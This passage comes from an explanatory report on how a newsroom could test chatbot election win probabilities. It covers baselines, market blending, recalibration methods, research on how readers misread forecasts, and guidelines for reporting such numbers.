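The newsroom should list the exact identifier of each model it tests, as Li and colleagues do (for example, "claude-opus-4-1-20250805"), because a company can change the model behind a chatbot's name. It should also save the full prompt and settings, and turn off web search so that the chatbot reads only the articles it is given.

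The rule for choosing those articles matters as much as the model. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) took 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026 and, every two days, saved the results that four commercial search services returned for them. They later gave the saved results to several language models. Switching the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the whole difference between the models.

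The newsroom might therefore search a fixed list of outlets for the ten latest articles that name both candidates, then merge near-copies of the same story. It must save the articles when it collects them, because a later search can reveal the outcome. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the questions had resolved, the results almost directly revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions, even with date filters.

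Averaging ten runs per race is sensible. *AIA Forecaster* found single runs unstable and a plain average hard to beat. Asking another language model to read all the forecasts and choose a number was much less accurate, because that model gave too much weight to outliers. The newsroom also needs a rule for refusals and unreadable answers, such as asking once more and then substituting the base rate. If it drops those answers, a chatbot that refuses the hardest races will look better than one that attempts them.

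The choice of forecast date can decide which forecaster scores better. In the 2026 Kansas Senate race, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave the Democrat 52% on 26 October, when Polymarket gave him 38%. A week later the superforecasters were at 55% and Polymarket was at 53%. He won, so the superforecasters had a large advantage on the earlier date and almost none on the later one. In the New York Times analysis that Political Wire quoted, markets had an advantage late in the race, which is another reason to fix the date in advance. The newsroom could use two dates, perhaps 30 days and one day before the vote, and report the results for both.

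Finally, whoever runs the test should publish every number before the polls close. Akashic's *The forecast scorecard* is a small example. The site locked and timestamped its 2026 forecasts, announced how it would score them, and promised to name every miss. It claims no score for 2018 or 2022 because it published no forecasts then.

### Four versions of the input

If the chatbot does well, the newsroom will want to know whether the articles helped or the chatbot just repeated the polls. It can find out by asking about every race four times, in separate chats:

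| Input | What the chatbot has to work with |
|---|---|
| Question only | Whatever it learned in training |
| News without polls or odds | Reporting on the candidates and the campaign |
| Full news | The same articles with polls, odds and forecasts left in |
| Polls or odds alone | The numbers from the full articles, as a plain list |

The most useful comparison is between forecasts the model makes from full news coverage and those it makes from polls or odds alone. If the two score equally well, the reporting added nothing to the polls or odds it contained. A second comparison, between news with the polls removed and the question alone, shows whether reporting improves the forecasts by itself, which matters for races that nobody polls. If the model scores surprisingly well from the question alone, the result may have leaked to it.

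An article with every percentage deleted may still reveal the polls by calling someone "the trailing challenger". Wheeler told chatbots to ignore polls, which leaves it unclear what they used. Tao and colleagues hid any search result that displayed the question's own market price. To check edited election articles, someone could read them and guess who leads in the polls. If that person does much better than someone who saw only the candidates' names, the articles probably still contain polling information.

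Kim and colleagues used nearly the same design for words in earnings calls, with the previous transcript as their second source of text. Nobody appears to have published the four-input version for a large set of elections.

### What to compare the forecasts with

| Comparison forecast | How to get it | What beating it would show |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | No data needed | The forecasts contain some information |
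| Base rate | How often the party in office held such seats in earlier elections | They separate one race from another |
| Simple poll rule | Φ(polling lead ÷ standard deviation), using past polling errors for that office | They do more than convert a lead into a percentage |
| Poll-based forecasting model | A published forecast | They improve on a careful statistical use of the polls |
| Market price | The price at the time of the chatbot's forecast | They improve on traders with money at stake |

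Testers most often leave out the simple poll rule, which takes a few minutes to apply in a spreadsheet. If a chatbot can't beat the rule, the newsroom has no reason to prefer the chatbot.

The market price used for comparison must date from the same moment as the chatbot's information. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models without access to news and compared their forecasts with prices on the prediction market Manifold at each model's training cutoff, rather than with final prices, which would have reflected months of later news. Even against these earlier prices, the models' Brier scores, a measure of error, averaged 1.95 times the market's.

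The newsroom should include both a poll-based model and a market, since neither is always harder to beat. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, scored forecasts of the 2024 US elections day by day. In the presidential race, markets without tight betting limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. In 24 House races, FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192 and Kalshi scored 0.241. Kalshi opened those House contracts only six days before the vote, and they drew less than $250,000 in total.

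The presidential gap is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from a single result, and the markets had given Donald Trump a chance 5 to 10 points higher than the leading models did. But the House scores are a good reason to check how much money has been bet in a market before treating its price as the standard.

The models and markets also overlap because they all depend directly or indirectly on opinion polls, as Fisher (2026) points out in *US midterms 2026*. FiftyPlusOne leaves market prices out of its model because traders use models like it to set those prices, so including them would be circular. A newsroom that wants separate comparisons should choose a model that excludes market prices.

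### Does the number improve the market price?

To test whether the chatbot adds information, average its forecast with the market price:

blend = (1 − *w*) × market price + *w* × chatbot's probability,

where *w* is the weight on the chatbot. If the blend has a better Brier score than the price alone, the chatbot has contributed something.

We can work out when this will happen. Call the price *m*, the chatbot's probability *p* and the outcome *y*. Expanding the squares gives

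blend's score − price's score = *w*²*A* − 2*wC*,

where *A* is the average of (*p* − *m*)² and *C* is the average of (*p* − *m*)(*y* − *m*). For a small weight the second term dominates, so the blend helps only if *C* is positive. That means the chatbot tends to be above the price when the price was too low, and below it when the price was too high. Some more algebra turns this into a rule that needs only the scores and the size of the disagreements: **a blend can help only if the chatbot's Brier score is worse than the price's by less than *A*.**

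For example, suppose the chatbot scores 0.200 and the price 0.190. If they typically differ by 5 points, *A* is 0.05², or 0.0025, which is smaller than the gap of 0.010, so giving the chatbot any weight won't help. If they typically differ by 15 points, *A* is 0.0225, the best weight on the chatbot is 28%, and the blend scores 0.188. The chatbot is equally inaccurate in both cases, but in the second its errors differ enough from the market's that the blend scores better than the price alone.

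The newsroom has to choose *w* from earlier elections, as Kim and colleagues chose their 30% on data they had set aside. A weight chosen after seeing the results can never make the score worse, because zero is one of the options. If the best weight is zero even with that hindsight, the failure is convincing. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) looked for the best blend of a combined statistical forecast and market prices on 16 questions about US flu hospitalizations, and found that the best weight on the market prices was zero.

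Results for language models are mixed. *AIA Forecaster*'s system passed this test on heavily traded markets. In Tao and colleagues' benchmark, two blends of model forecasts and prices scored 0.189 and 0.179, both worse than the price alone, which scored 0.176 (lower is better).

A blend can also improve a badly calibrated price without adding any information. Suppose candidates priced at 90 cents win only 80% of the time. Mixing in a constant 50% with a weight of 20% lowers the 90% to 82%, which is much closer to the truth. A chatbot whose probabilities are too close to 50% would have the same effect. Similarly, an overconfident chatbot can improve an underconfident forecast. FiftyPlusOne reported in August that candidates its model gave a 75% chance had won about 82% of the time in back-tests, so mixing in such a chatbot might have helped. The newsroom should therefore recalibrate the comparison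 forecast on earlier elections before testing whether the chatbot still improves it.

Any improvement over market prices is likely to be small. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which proposes a public benchmark for forecasting programs, estimates that even a good program would beat the prices in heavily traded markets by only 0.01 to 0.03.

### Measuring uncertainty by election night

A paired comparison of two forecasters subtracts one's squared error from the other's in each race and averages the differences. This removes much of the noise, because an upset usually increases both forecasters' errors. Li and colleagues used this method for their models and estimated the uncertainty by resampling individual questions. That is reasonable for thousands of mostly unrelated questions, but it would greatly understate the uncertainty for races that share a national polling error.

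For elections, the newsroom should average the differences within each night and treat each night as one observation. Suppose it has six nights with 50 races each, and the chatbot's score minus the market's averages −0.030, −0.022, +0.018, −0.026, +0.012 and −0.012. The overall average is −0.010, in the chatbot's favour. The standard deviation of the six numbers is 0.020, so the standard error is 0.020 ÷ √6, or 0.008. With only six observations, a 95% interval extends about 2.6 standard errors each way, from −0.031 to +0.011, so the chatbot may be better or worse than the market.

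Suppose the newsroom had treated the 300 races as independent. If the differences in single races have a standard deviation of 0.08, the standard error is 0.08 ÷ √300, or about 0.005, and the interval runs from −0.019 to −0.001. Because this interval excludes zero, the newsroom would have announced that its chatbot beats the market.

With a single night, as in Good Judgment's comparison on 16 Senate races, there is no variation between nights to measure.

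### Correcting the percentages

If candidates to whom a chatbot gives a 90% chance win only 80% of the time, the newsroom can recalibrate the chatbot's probabilities before publishing them. Halving the probabilities would be the wrong correction, because it would turn a 90% favourite into a 45% underdog. Halving their distance from 50% would also be wrong. It would turn 90% into a reasonable 70%, but it would also turn 99% into 74.5%, which is absurdly low for a candidate who is 30 points ahead.

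*Platt scaling*, the usual method, works with *log-odds*. A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20. The corrected log-odds are

*a* × log-odds + *b*,

where *a* and *b* are the numbers that best fit earlier results. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0, the 2.20 becomes 1.32. That corresponds to odds of about 3.7 to 1, or 79%. An *a* below 1 moves every forecast toward 50%, and an *a* above 1 moves it away.

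| Stated probability | Halve the distance from 50% | Log-odds × 0.6 | Log-odds × 1.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 52.5% | 53% | 59% |
| 62% | 56% | 57% | 70% |
| 80% | 65% | 70% | 92% |
| 90% | 70% | 79% | 98% |
| 99% | 74.5% | 94% | 99.97% |

The last column uses a multiplier of the square root of 3, which Yuan and colleagues took from earlier work on systems that hedge too much. Recalibrating with it made their own system's Brier score slightly worse.

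Language models err in different directions. *AIA Forecaster* describes models that give 60% when the true chance is about 85% and so need an *a* above 1, while the models on KalshiBench were overconfident and need an *a* below 1. A newsroom that copies someone else's multiplier may therefore make its chatbot's probabilities worse.

*Isotonic regression* sorts the earlier forecasts from lowest to highest and replaces them with observed winning rates, merging neighbouring groups wherever a higher forecast had a lower winning rate. If candidates given 70% won 66% of the time and an equal number given 75% won 60% of the time, both forecasts become 63%. Because it doesn't assume a formula, this method can correct faults that a single multiplier can't, but it needs more data than elections usually provide.

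For a race with two candidates, the newsroom should set *b* to zero. Otherwise the corrected chances won't add up to 100%. For example, with *a* at 1 and *b* at −0.5, chances of 62% and 38% become 50% and 27%.

### The Beta-Bernoulli method

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, proposed a more elaborate correction in May 2026. They trained a small language model, with about a billion parameters, to read a question along with a larger model's forecast and produce a range of plausible probabilities. The range is a mixture of five *beta distributions*, which are curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. One beta distribution might be narrow and another wide, both centred on 60%. The average of the mixture is the corrected forecast, and its width measures how uncertain that forecast is. (The "Bernoulli" part is the single yes-or-no outcome.)

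An outcome alone can't teach the small model how wide the range should be, because each event happens once. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained it on forecasts by people on Metaculus and on the movement of Polymarket prices. They used 7,824 questions resolved before April 2025 for training and tested the result on 1,614 resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4:

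| Forecast | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's stated probability | 0.146 | 10.4 points |
| After Platt scaling | 0.129 | 3.4 points |
| After isotonic regression | 0.129 | 3.8 points |
| After the Beta-Bernoulli method | 0.125 | 2.7 points |

The new method improved the score from 0.146 to 0.125, but 83% of the events in the test set didn't happen, so a constant forecast of 17% would have scored 0.141, better than Claude's uncorrected answers. The two older methods achieved about four-fifths of the improvement. The rest probably comes from the new method's use of the text of the question, which lets it correct two 70% forecasts differently, while Platt scaling has to correct both the same way.

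The more important result for the newsroom is that some corrections made one model's calibration worse on a different site. Dai and colleagues applied corrections learned from Metaculus and Polymarket to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, using two Qwen models. Platt scaling raised the larger model's calibration error from 9.7 to 14.8 points, and isotonic regression raised it to 14.1. The new Beta-Bernoulli method lowered it to 5.9. Judging by the scores, events happened more often in the Kalshi set, so a correction fitted to questions that more often resolved "no" may have pushed the forecasts too low. Only 64 of the Kalshi questions were about elections, so even the new method's success is weak evidence that it would work for governor's races.

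The newsroom should fit its correction on similar elections held after the model's training cutoff and before the test elections. Fitting it on the test elections themselves would almost guarantee good calibration, so the result wouldn't be evidence that the correction works on new elections. The newsroom also has to refit the correction whenever the model, the prompt or the choice of articles changes. With few elections to learn from, estimating only *a* is safer than using isotonic regression or training a second model.

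### Reading the results

Suppose the newsroom pools 60 election nights from several countries, with 20 close races on each. The numbers below are invented. The first table groups the chatbot's full-news forecasts by the chance they gave the favourite:

| Chance given to the favourite | Average forecast | Share who won | Races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 55% | 55% | 300 |
| 60% to 70% | 65% | 64% | 375 |
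| 70% to 80% | 75% | 74% | 340 |
| Above 80% | 84% | 82% | 185 |

Every group is within 2 points, so the chatbot meets the 5-point standard for calibration. Chance could easily move the top group's winning rate by 5 points, so the chatbot might still be slightly miscalibrated.

The second table compares the full-news forecasts, which scored 0.212, with everything else. A negative difference means the full-news forecasts did better, and the margins are 95% intervals calculated by night.

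| Forecast | Brier score | Full news minus this forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | −0.038 ± 0.016 |
| Base rate | 0.248 | −0.036 ± 0.016 |
| Chatbot, question only | 0.246 | −0.034 ± 0.015 |
| Chatbot, news without polls or odds | 0.238 | −0.026 ± 0.013 |
| Simple poll rule | 0.214 | −0.002 ± 0.006 |
| Chatbot, polls or odds alone | 0.213 | −0.001 ± 0.004 |
| Poll-based forecasting model | 0.205 | +0.007 ± 0.006 |
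| Market price | 0.203 | +0.009 ± 0.006 |

The chatbot clearly beats the base rate and ties with the simple poll rule. Its score is 0.009 worse than the market's, and their probabilities typically differ by 8 percentage points, so *A* is 0.0064. Because 0.009 is larger than *A*, no blend of the two can score better than the price alone, and the chatbot fails the test for added information. The newsroom's planned blend of 80% price and 20% chatbot scores 0.204.

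A pass on the calibration test would justify telling readers that when this set-up gives a candidate 70%, the candidate has roughly a 70% chance of winning, at least in close races like those in the test. Beating the base rate would justify using the chatbot to sort a long list of polled races when nobody has time to build a forecast for each, although the tie with the simple poll rule means a spreadsheet applying that rule would work equally well.

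For races without polls, the relevant score is 0.238, from news without polls or odds. Neither result would justify using the full-news score for these races, and the newsroom would need to test them separately before publishing percentages for them.

The chatbot failed the test for added information, so its number doesn't justify betting against the market or adjusting a published forecast toward it, and it shouldn't be presented as a second opinion. Where a market price or a good poll-based forecast exists, the newsroom should publish that instead. If the chatbot's percentages had been poorly calibrated but had improved forecasts based on a recalibrated market price, they would still be unfit to publish unadjusted, but a forecaster could use them as one input to a better forecast.

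## How the numbers are mistaken for forecasts, and how to report them

Most published chatbot percentages have never been put through a test like the newsroom's. They still look like forecasts with a good record because they use the same kind of number and similar wording, and often come with reasons.

### Why an untested percentage looks like a forecast

Election coverage contains several kinds of percentage that are easy to confuse. Voting Monitor's *Ohio Senate Race 2026*, a page that tracks what chatbots tell voters, puts three of them side by side. In early October its figures for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, were:

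| Figure for Brown | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 47.0% | How often chatbots picked Brown when Ohio voters asked about the race |
| 60.5% | Brown's chance of winning, according to prediction markets |
| 47.8% | Brown's share of the vote in polls |

The page is labeled "not a forecast". But someone who saw only "AI: Brown 47%" might think Brown was the underdog, even though the chatbots picked the Republican, Jon Husted, only 33.1% of the time. The confusion could be worse in Alaska. Voting Monitor's *Alaska Senate Race 2026* reports that chatbots asked who should get an Alaska voter's vote picked the Republican, Dan Sullivan, about 55% of the time, while markets gave the Democrat, Mary Peltola, a 74% chance of winning. These figures are compatible because the chatbots were recommending a candidate, while the markets were predicting the winner.

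Exact digits make a probability look calculated, but even a calculated probability can depend heavily on one assumption. In *My prediction on 2024 election with help from chatgpt*, a blogger had ChatGPT calculate Kamala Harris's chance of winning from her chances in seven swing states, such as 50.1% in Pennsylvania and 49.6% in Georgia. ChatGPT ran a simulation and returned 55.2%. Seven independent coin flips would give about the same result, because Harris needed 44 of the 93 electoral votes at stake, slightly less than half. If a single national polling error had decided all seven states together, her chance would have been about 50%, so the assumption about polling errors changed the answer by about 5 points.

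A fluent explanation can be just as misleading. Suppose a chatbot justifies its 62% for the governor by citing a small polling lead, the advantage of incumbency and an unpopular president. These reasons would fit 55% or 75% equally well, but a reader who knows that all three are true may accept the 62% too.

Agreement among chatbots is also weaker evidence than it looks. All ten of Wheeler's chatbots picked the Democrats after using mostly the same websites. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced the sources five models used for the 2026 Senate races and found that they differed, with Grok favouring the New York Times and Claude relying on Wikipedia. But two models that use different pages may still rely on the same poll.

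### A betting company asks ChatGPT

Shortly before the 2024 presidential election, the British gambling firm Bonus Code Bets asked ChatGPT to analyse the possible outcomes. Business Today's *US elections 2024* (2024) reported that ChatGPT projected wins for Harris in Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin and Nevada, and listed Arizona, Georgia and North Carolina as possible wins for Donald Trump. Together with the states that were not in doubt, the four projected wins would have given Harris 276 electoral votes, six more than she needed.

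Trump won all seven states and the election, by 312 electoral votes to 226. All four picks for Harris were wrong.

The article's headline described the picks as "what ChatGPT predicted", but the text left out the prompt, the version of ChatGPT and the date of the request. It attributed the picks to "publicly available data" and whatever the company had entered, so a reader couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had access to any polls. It also gave no probabilities. Four wrong picks would be a bad result if ChatGPT had given Harris a 90% chance in each state, but unremarkable if it had given her 51%. The article warned only in its last paragraph that ChatGPT may not be a reliable predictor.

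ChatGPT gave other people different answers during the same campaign, so an editor could have reported a Harris victory, a toss-up or a dark-horse win as its prediction. When Newsweek asked in October, ChatGPT answered that the race was very competitive and difficult to predict with certainty, according to Asia Business Daily's *Will Trump Win the US Presidential Election?*. On Election Day, Firstpost's *From ChatGPT to viral hippo Moo Deng, all the predictions* (2024) published a ChatGPT answer in verse predicting that neither candidate would win and that "a dark horse" would take power.

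Firstpost listed the verse beside Nate Silver's final forecast, which gave Trump a 51.5% chance, and the choice of a baby hippo in Thailand, which correctly picked Trump by running to a watermelon with his name on it. Silver's forecast also included a warning that a polling error in either direction would produce "a relative blowout", which neither the hippo's choice nor a list of state picks could express. Trump's sweep of the swing states was that kind of result.

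### Six models and 42,265 imaginary voters

A more elaborate example came from Britain in June 2026. On the day of a parliamentary by-election in Makerfield, researchers ran six models as a simulated electorate, as University of Salford's *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* (2026) describes. They used census data to create 42,265 voters, each with a one-line description. They gave each model the same briefing and the list of 14 candidates, and asked it to vote as each person in turn. (Two of the models voted for only 1% of the electorate.)

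Labour's Andy Burnham won with 54.8% of the vote to 34.5% for Reform UK's Robert Kenyon, but four of the six models had Kenyon winning. The models' figures for Reform ranged from 38.5% to 80.5%, so all six were too high, the highest by 46 points.

With 42,265 simulated votes, the sampling error is only about half a percentage point. Someone who treated sampling error as the only source of error would have given Burnham a practically 100% chance of winning based on GPT-5.4-mini's votes, and Kenyon a practically 100% chance based on Grok-4.3's. Simulating more voters could not have fixed this. James Ransom, the study's lead author, said that the models reproduced differences by age and sex but missed what decides a by-election, such as a strong local candidate and tactical voting.

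Richard Whittle, who led the experiment with Ransom, concluded that "which model you ask matters more than how you ask it". The experiment is strong evidence that the choice of model matters, but it can't show that this matters more than how the question is asked, because every model received the same briefing and instructions. But the researchers named the models, described the method and reported the disagreement, so readers could see how little they should rely on any single model's answer.

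### What people make of an 87% chance

Even a well-tested win probability is easy to misread. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race between candidate A, who shared the respondent's views, and candidate B, who did not. Some respondents saw A's expected share of the vote, some saw A's chance of winning, and some saw both. The vote shares ranged from 45% to 55%, and the corresponding chances of winning from 13% to 87%.

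At the top of that range, the average answers were:

| What respondents saw | Share of the vote they expected for A | Chance of winning they gave A |
|---|---|---|
| "55% of the vote" | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| "87% chance of winning" | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the chance of winning expected a landslide. Across all the forecasts, they were also about 7 points more certain of who would win, on a scale of 0 to 100, than people who saw a vote share. Some confused the two numbers. Among those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% put Candidate A's vote share within a point of that chance, compared with 2.1% of those who saw both numbers.

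The extra certainty was not necessarily a mistake. People who saw "87%" underestimated A's chance of winning by 17 points, while people who saw "55% of the vote" underestimated it by 27. Pew Research Center's *Use of election forecasts in campaign coverage can confuse voters* (2018), a summary by one of the researchers, notes that the study does not show that forecasts make voters overestimate a candidate's chances.

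The 87% was a cautious figure. With the polling errors assumed at the start of this report, a candidate with 55% of the vote, and so a 10-point lead, would usually have a 95% to 99% chance of winning. Westwood and colleagues calculated the 87% from the spread among individual simulated surveys, which is wider than the margin of error of plus or minus 2 points they showed some respondents. If that margin had described the uncertainty in the result, A would have been almost certain to win. Showing the margin made no difference to respondents' judgements, which suggests that printing a range may not stop readers from taking a number too literally.

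### Whether forecasts keep people from voting

In a second experiment, Westwood and colleagues had 1,171 people play five rounds of an election game. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams. Voting cost $1 and raised the team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw their team's expected vote share and chance of winning, both of which the researchers had set at random.

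Players voted less when the chance of winning was further from 50%. A 20-point move away from even odds reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.1), and a 40-point move reduced it by 6.9. By the same estimate, a 62% chance would reduce voting by about 2 points. The vote share had no detectable effect, but this doesn't show that people ignore vote shares. The researchers kept vote shares within 10 points of even, while some chances of winning were 40 points or more from even, and the estimated effect per point was fairly similar for both.

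There are good reasons to doubt that real turnout would fall this much. People vote out of duty or habit as well as to affect the result, and the game mostly left out those first two motives. In the first experiment, about 93% of respondents said they would vote, whichever kind of forecast they saw. Field experiments have had mixed results. Telling people by telephone that a race was close raised turnout among those who answered, but postcards with a similar message had no detectable effect, perhaps because people didn't read them.

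Lower turnout also needn't change who wins. In the game, the researchers found no difference between teams that were ahead and teams that were behind. To change the winner, a forecast would have to reach or affect one side's voters more than the other's. Westwood and colleagues argue that this could have happened in 2016, when the audience for forecasting sites leaned left and Hillary Clinton narrowly lost several states. That is possible, but the game can't show that it happened.

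A natural experiment they cite provides better evidence. Some French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland were out, and turnout there was 12 points lower under that arrangement. But an exit poll is much closer to a final result than a forecast of 62% is. Overall, the experiments are good evidence that people misread win probabilities and weaker evidence that forecasts stop many of them from voting.

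These were also conventional forecasts, which the researchers attributed to "a prominent group of statisticians". People might trust a chatbot's 87% less, or more because they think a machine is neutral. Conference notes on snurb.info about research into ChatGPT-generated election polls report that people tend to trust polls regardless of how reliable the polling institute is. If the same is true of forecasts, naming a chatbot as the source won't make readers much more careful. An experiment could test this by showing everyone the same percentage and changing only the source it names.

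### How many voters ask chatbots

About one in seven US voters used AI to get election information in 2024, according to a survey quoted in Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups*. By 2026 about half of American adults used chatbots, and 42% of those users searched for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). In a Dutch survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), young people were the most willing to ask AI for voting advice, with 17.2% of those aged 18 to 34 saying they were likely to do so, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. None of these surveys measured how many people ask AI who will win.

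The day before the 2026 midterms, McQue reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. A Forum AI study released in May found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

A chatbot that is wrong about who is running or who holds a seat will base its percentage on that mistake, though the study didn't score win probabilities. Searching the internet instead may be no better. The UK's AI Security Institute found that researching political issues with a chatbot increased people's belief in true information, and reduced belief in false information, as much as searching the internet did, but it tested only short sessions during one election.

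AI companies don't reliably stop their chatbots from answering such questions. Firstpost reported that Google's Gemini replied in 2024 that it couldn't help with "elections and political figures right now", but in October 2026 it was one of the ten chatbots that picked winners for Wheeler. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) found that chatbots declined to choose a candidate and then chose one. So an answer isn't a sign that the company vouches for its chatbot's forecasts.

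### What to tell the reader

Anyone who publishes a chatbot's win probability should give seven details with it:

| Detail | What readers can't judge without it |
|---|---|
| Model, version and date | Which system answered, and what had happened in the race by then |
| Exact prompt | Whether the number is a chance of winning, a vote share or a recommendation |
| Articles or other sources supplied | Whether the model had current information about the right race |
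| Range of answers over repeated runs | Whether 62% could as easily have been 55% |
| Any polls, odds or forecasts in the text | Whether the number is an independent estimate or a copy |
| Scored record, or a statement that there is none | Whether such numbers have turned out right before |
| A forecast that does have a record | Whether the chatbot's number is unusual, and what to believe instead |

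The Business Today article gave none of these in full.

A scored record has to include every forecast, not just the one people remember. In October 2026, *The data scientist who called Trump's 2024 win* (Tully, 2026) reported that Thomas Miller of Northwestern University gave the Democrats a 78% chance of winning the Senate. The headline refers to Miller's forecast from a week before the 2024 election, when his model had Trump ahead by 345 electoral votes to 193, as Fortune (2024) reported at the time. But earlier that month Fortune had reported that the same model had Harris far in the lead, and a scored record would include that forecast too.

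Now suppose a news site publishes this sentence about the governor's race:

> AI gives the governor a 62.4% chance of re-election.

With invented details, a better version would be:

> A forecasting site with a published record forecasts that the governor will get 51.5% of the vote and gives the governor a 77% chance of winning. On 20 October we also asked a chatbot, Model X (version 2.1), for the governor's chance of winning. Over ten runs its answers ranged from 54% to 71% and averaged about 62%. We had given it ten news articles, which included two polls and a betting price. Nobody has scored this method on past elections. The full prompt and the list of articles are below.

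The new version is much longer, and it starts with the forecast that has a track record. It gives that forecast's predicted vote share next to the chance of winning, because fewer respondents in Westwood and colleagues' study confused the two when they saw both. It also drops the decimal, which is meaningless when the answers differ by 17 points.

Writers often explain a 62% chance by saying that the candidate would win about 62 of 100 such elections. People understand this wording better, but it is appropriate only for a forecast that has passed a calibration test. Using it for an untested chatbot's number wrongly implies that the chatbot has a record of calibrated forecasts.

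A headline has no room for seven details, but it can at least identify the kind of forecast. Fortune, for example, put "(non-AI)" in a headline about Miller's model, which Tully wrote about at the end of October. A site could similarly write "untested chatbot estimate".

### Publishing the number or withholding it

The best argument for publishing is that readers can get a number from a chatbot in seconds, without any of the seven details. An article that reports ten runs ranging from 54% to 71% shows them how much the answer varies, which a single request would not. Publishing before the vote also creates a public record of chatbots' election forecasts that other people can score, which won't exist if everyone withholds them. In a race without polls or a betting market, the chatbot's number may be the only one available, although its accuracy is least certain there.

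The first argument for withholding the numbers is that readers can miss or ignore the labels attached to them. Westwood and colleagues' respondents ignored the margin of error, and Business Today's readers had to reach the last paragraph to find the warning. Other people can repeat a number without its label. Before Brazil's presidential runoff, right-wing politicians promoted Polymarket's odds as an accurate test of the race, according to Gulf Times' *Brazil’s right embraces election betting odds amid growing polls scepticism* (2026). A campaign could use a favourable chatbot percentage in the same way.

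A wrong number can also spread to other forecasts. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live model misread partial results and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House. Westwood and colleagues report that the odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50% and US government bond yields briefly rose too. Chatbots that search the web make this easier, because one chatbot can use another's published 62% in producing its own answer.

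On balance, coverage of who is winning shouldn't include an untested number if a forecast with a track record is available. The labels reduce the harm, but readers gain too little from the number to justify the remaining risk. A newsroom can build a track record by posting its chatbot forecasts as a dataset before the vote. It can also print the numbers in a story about chatbots, as Voting Monitor does, because what chatbots tell voters is newsworthy even when it is wrong.
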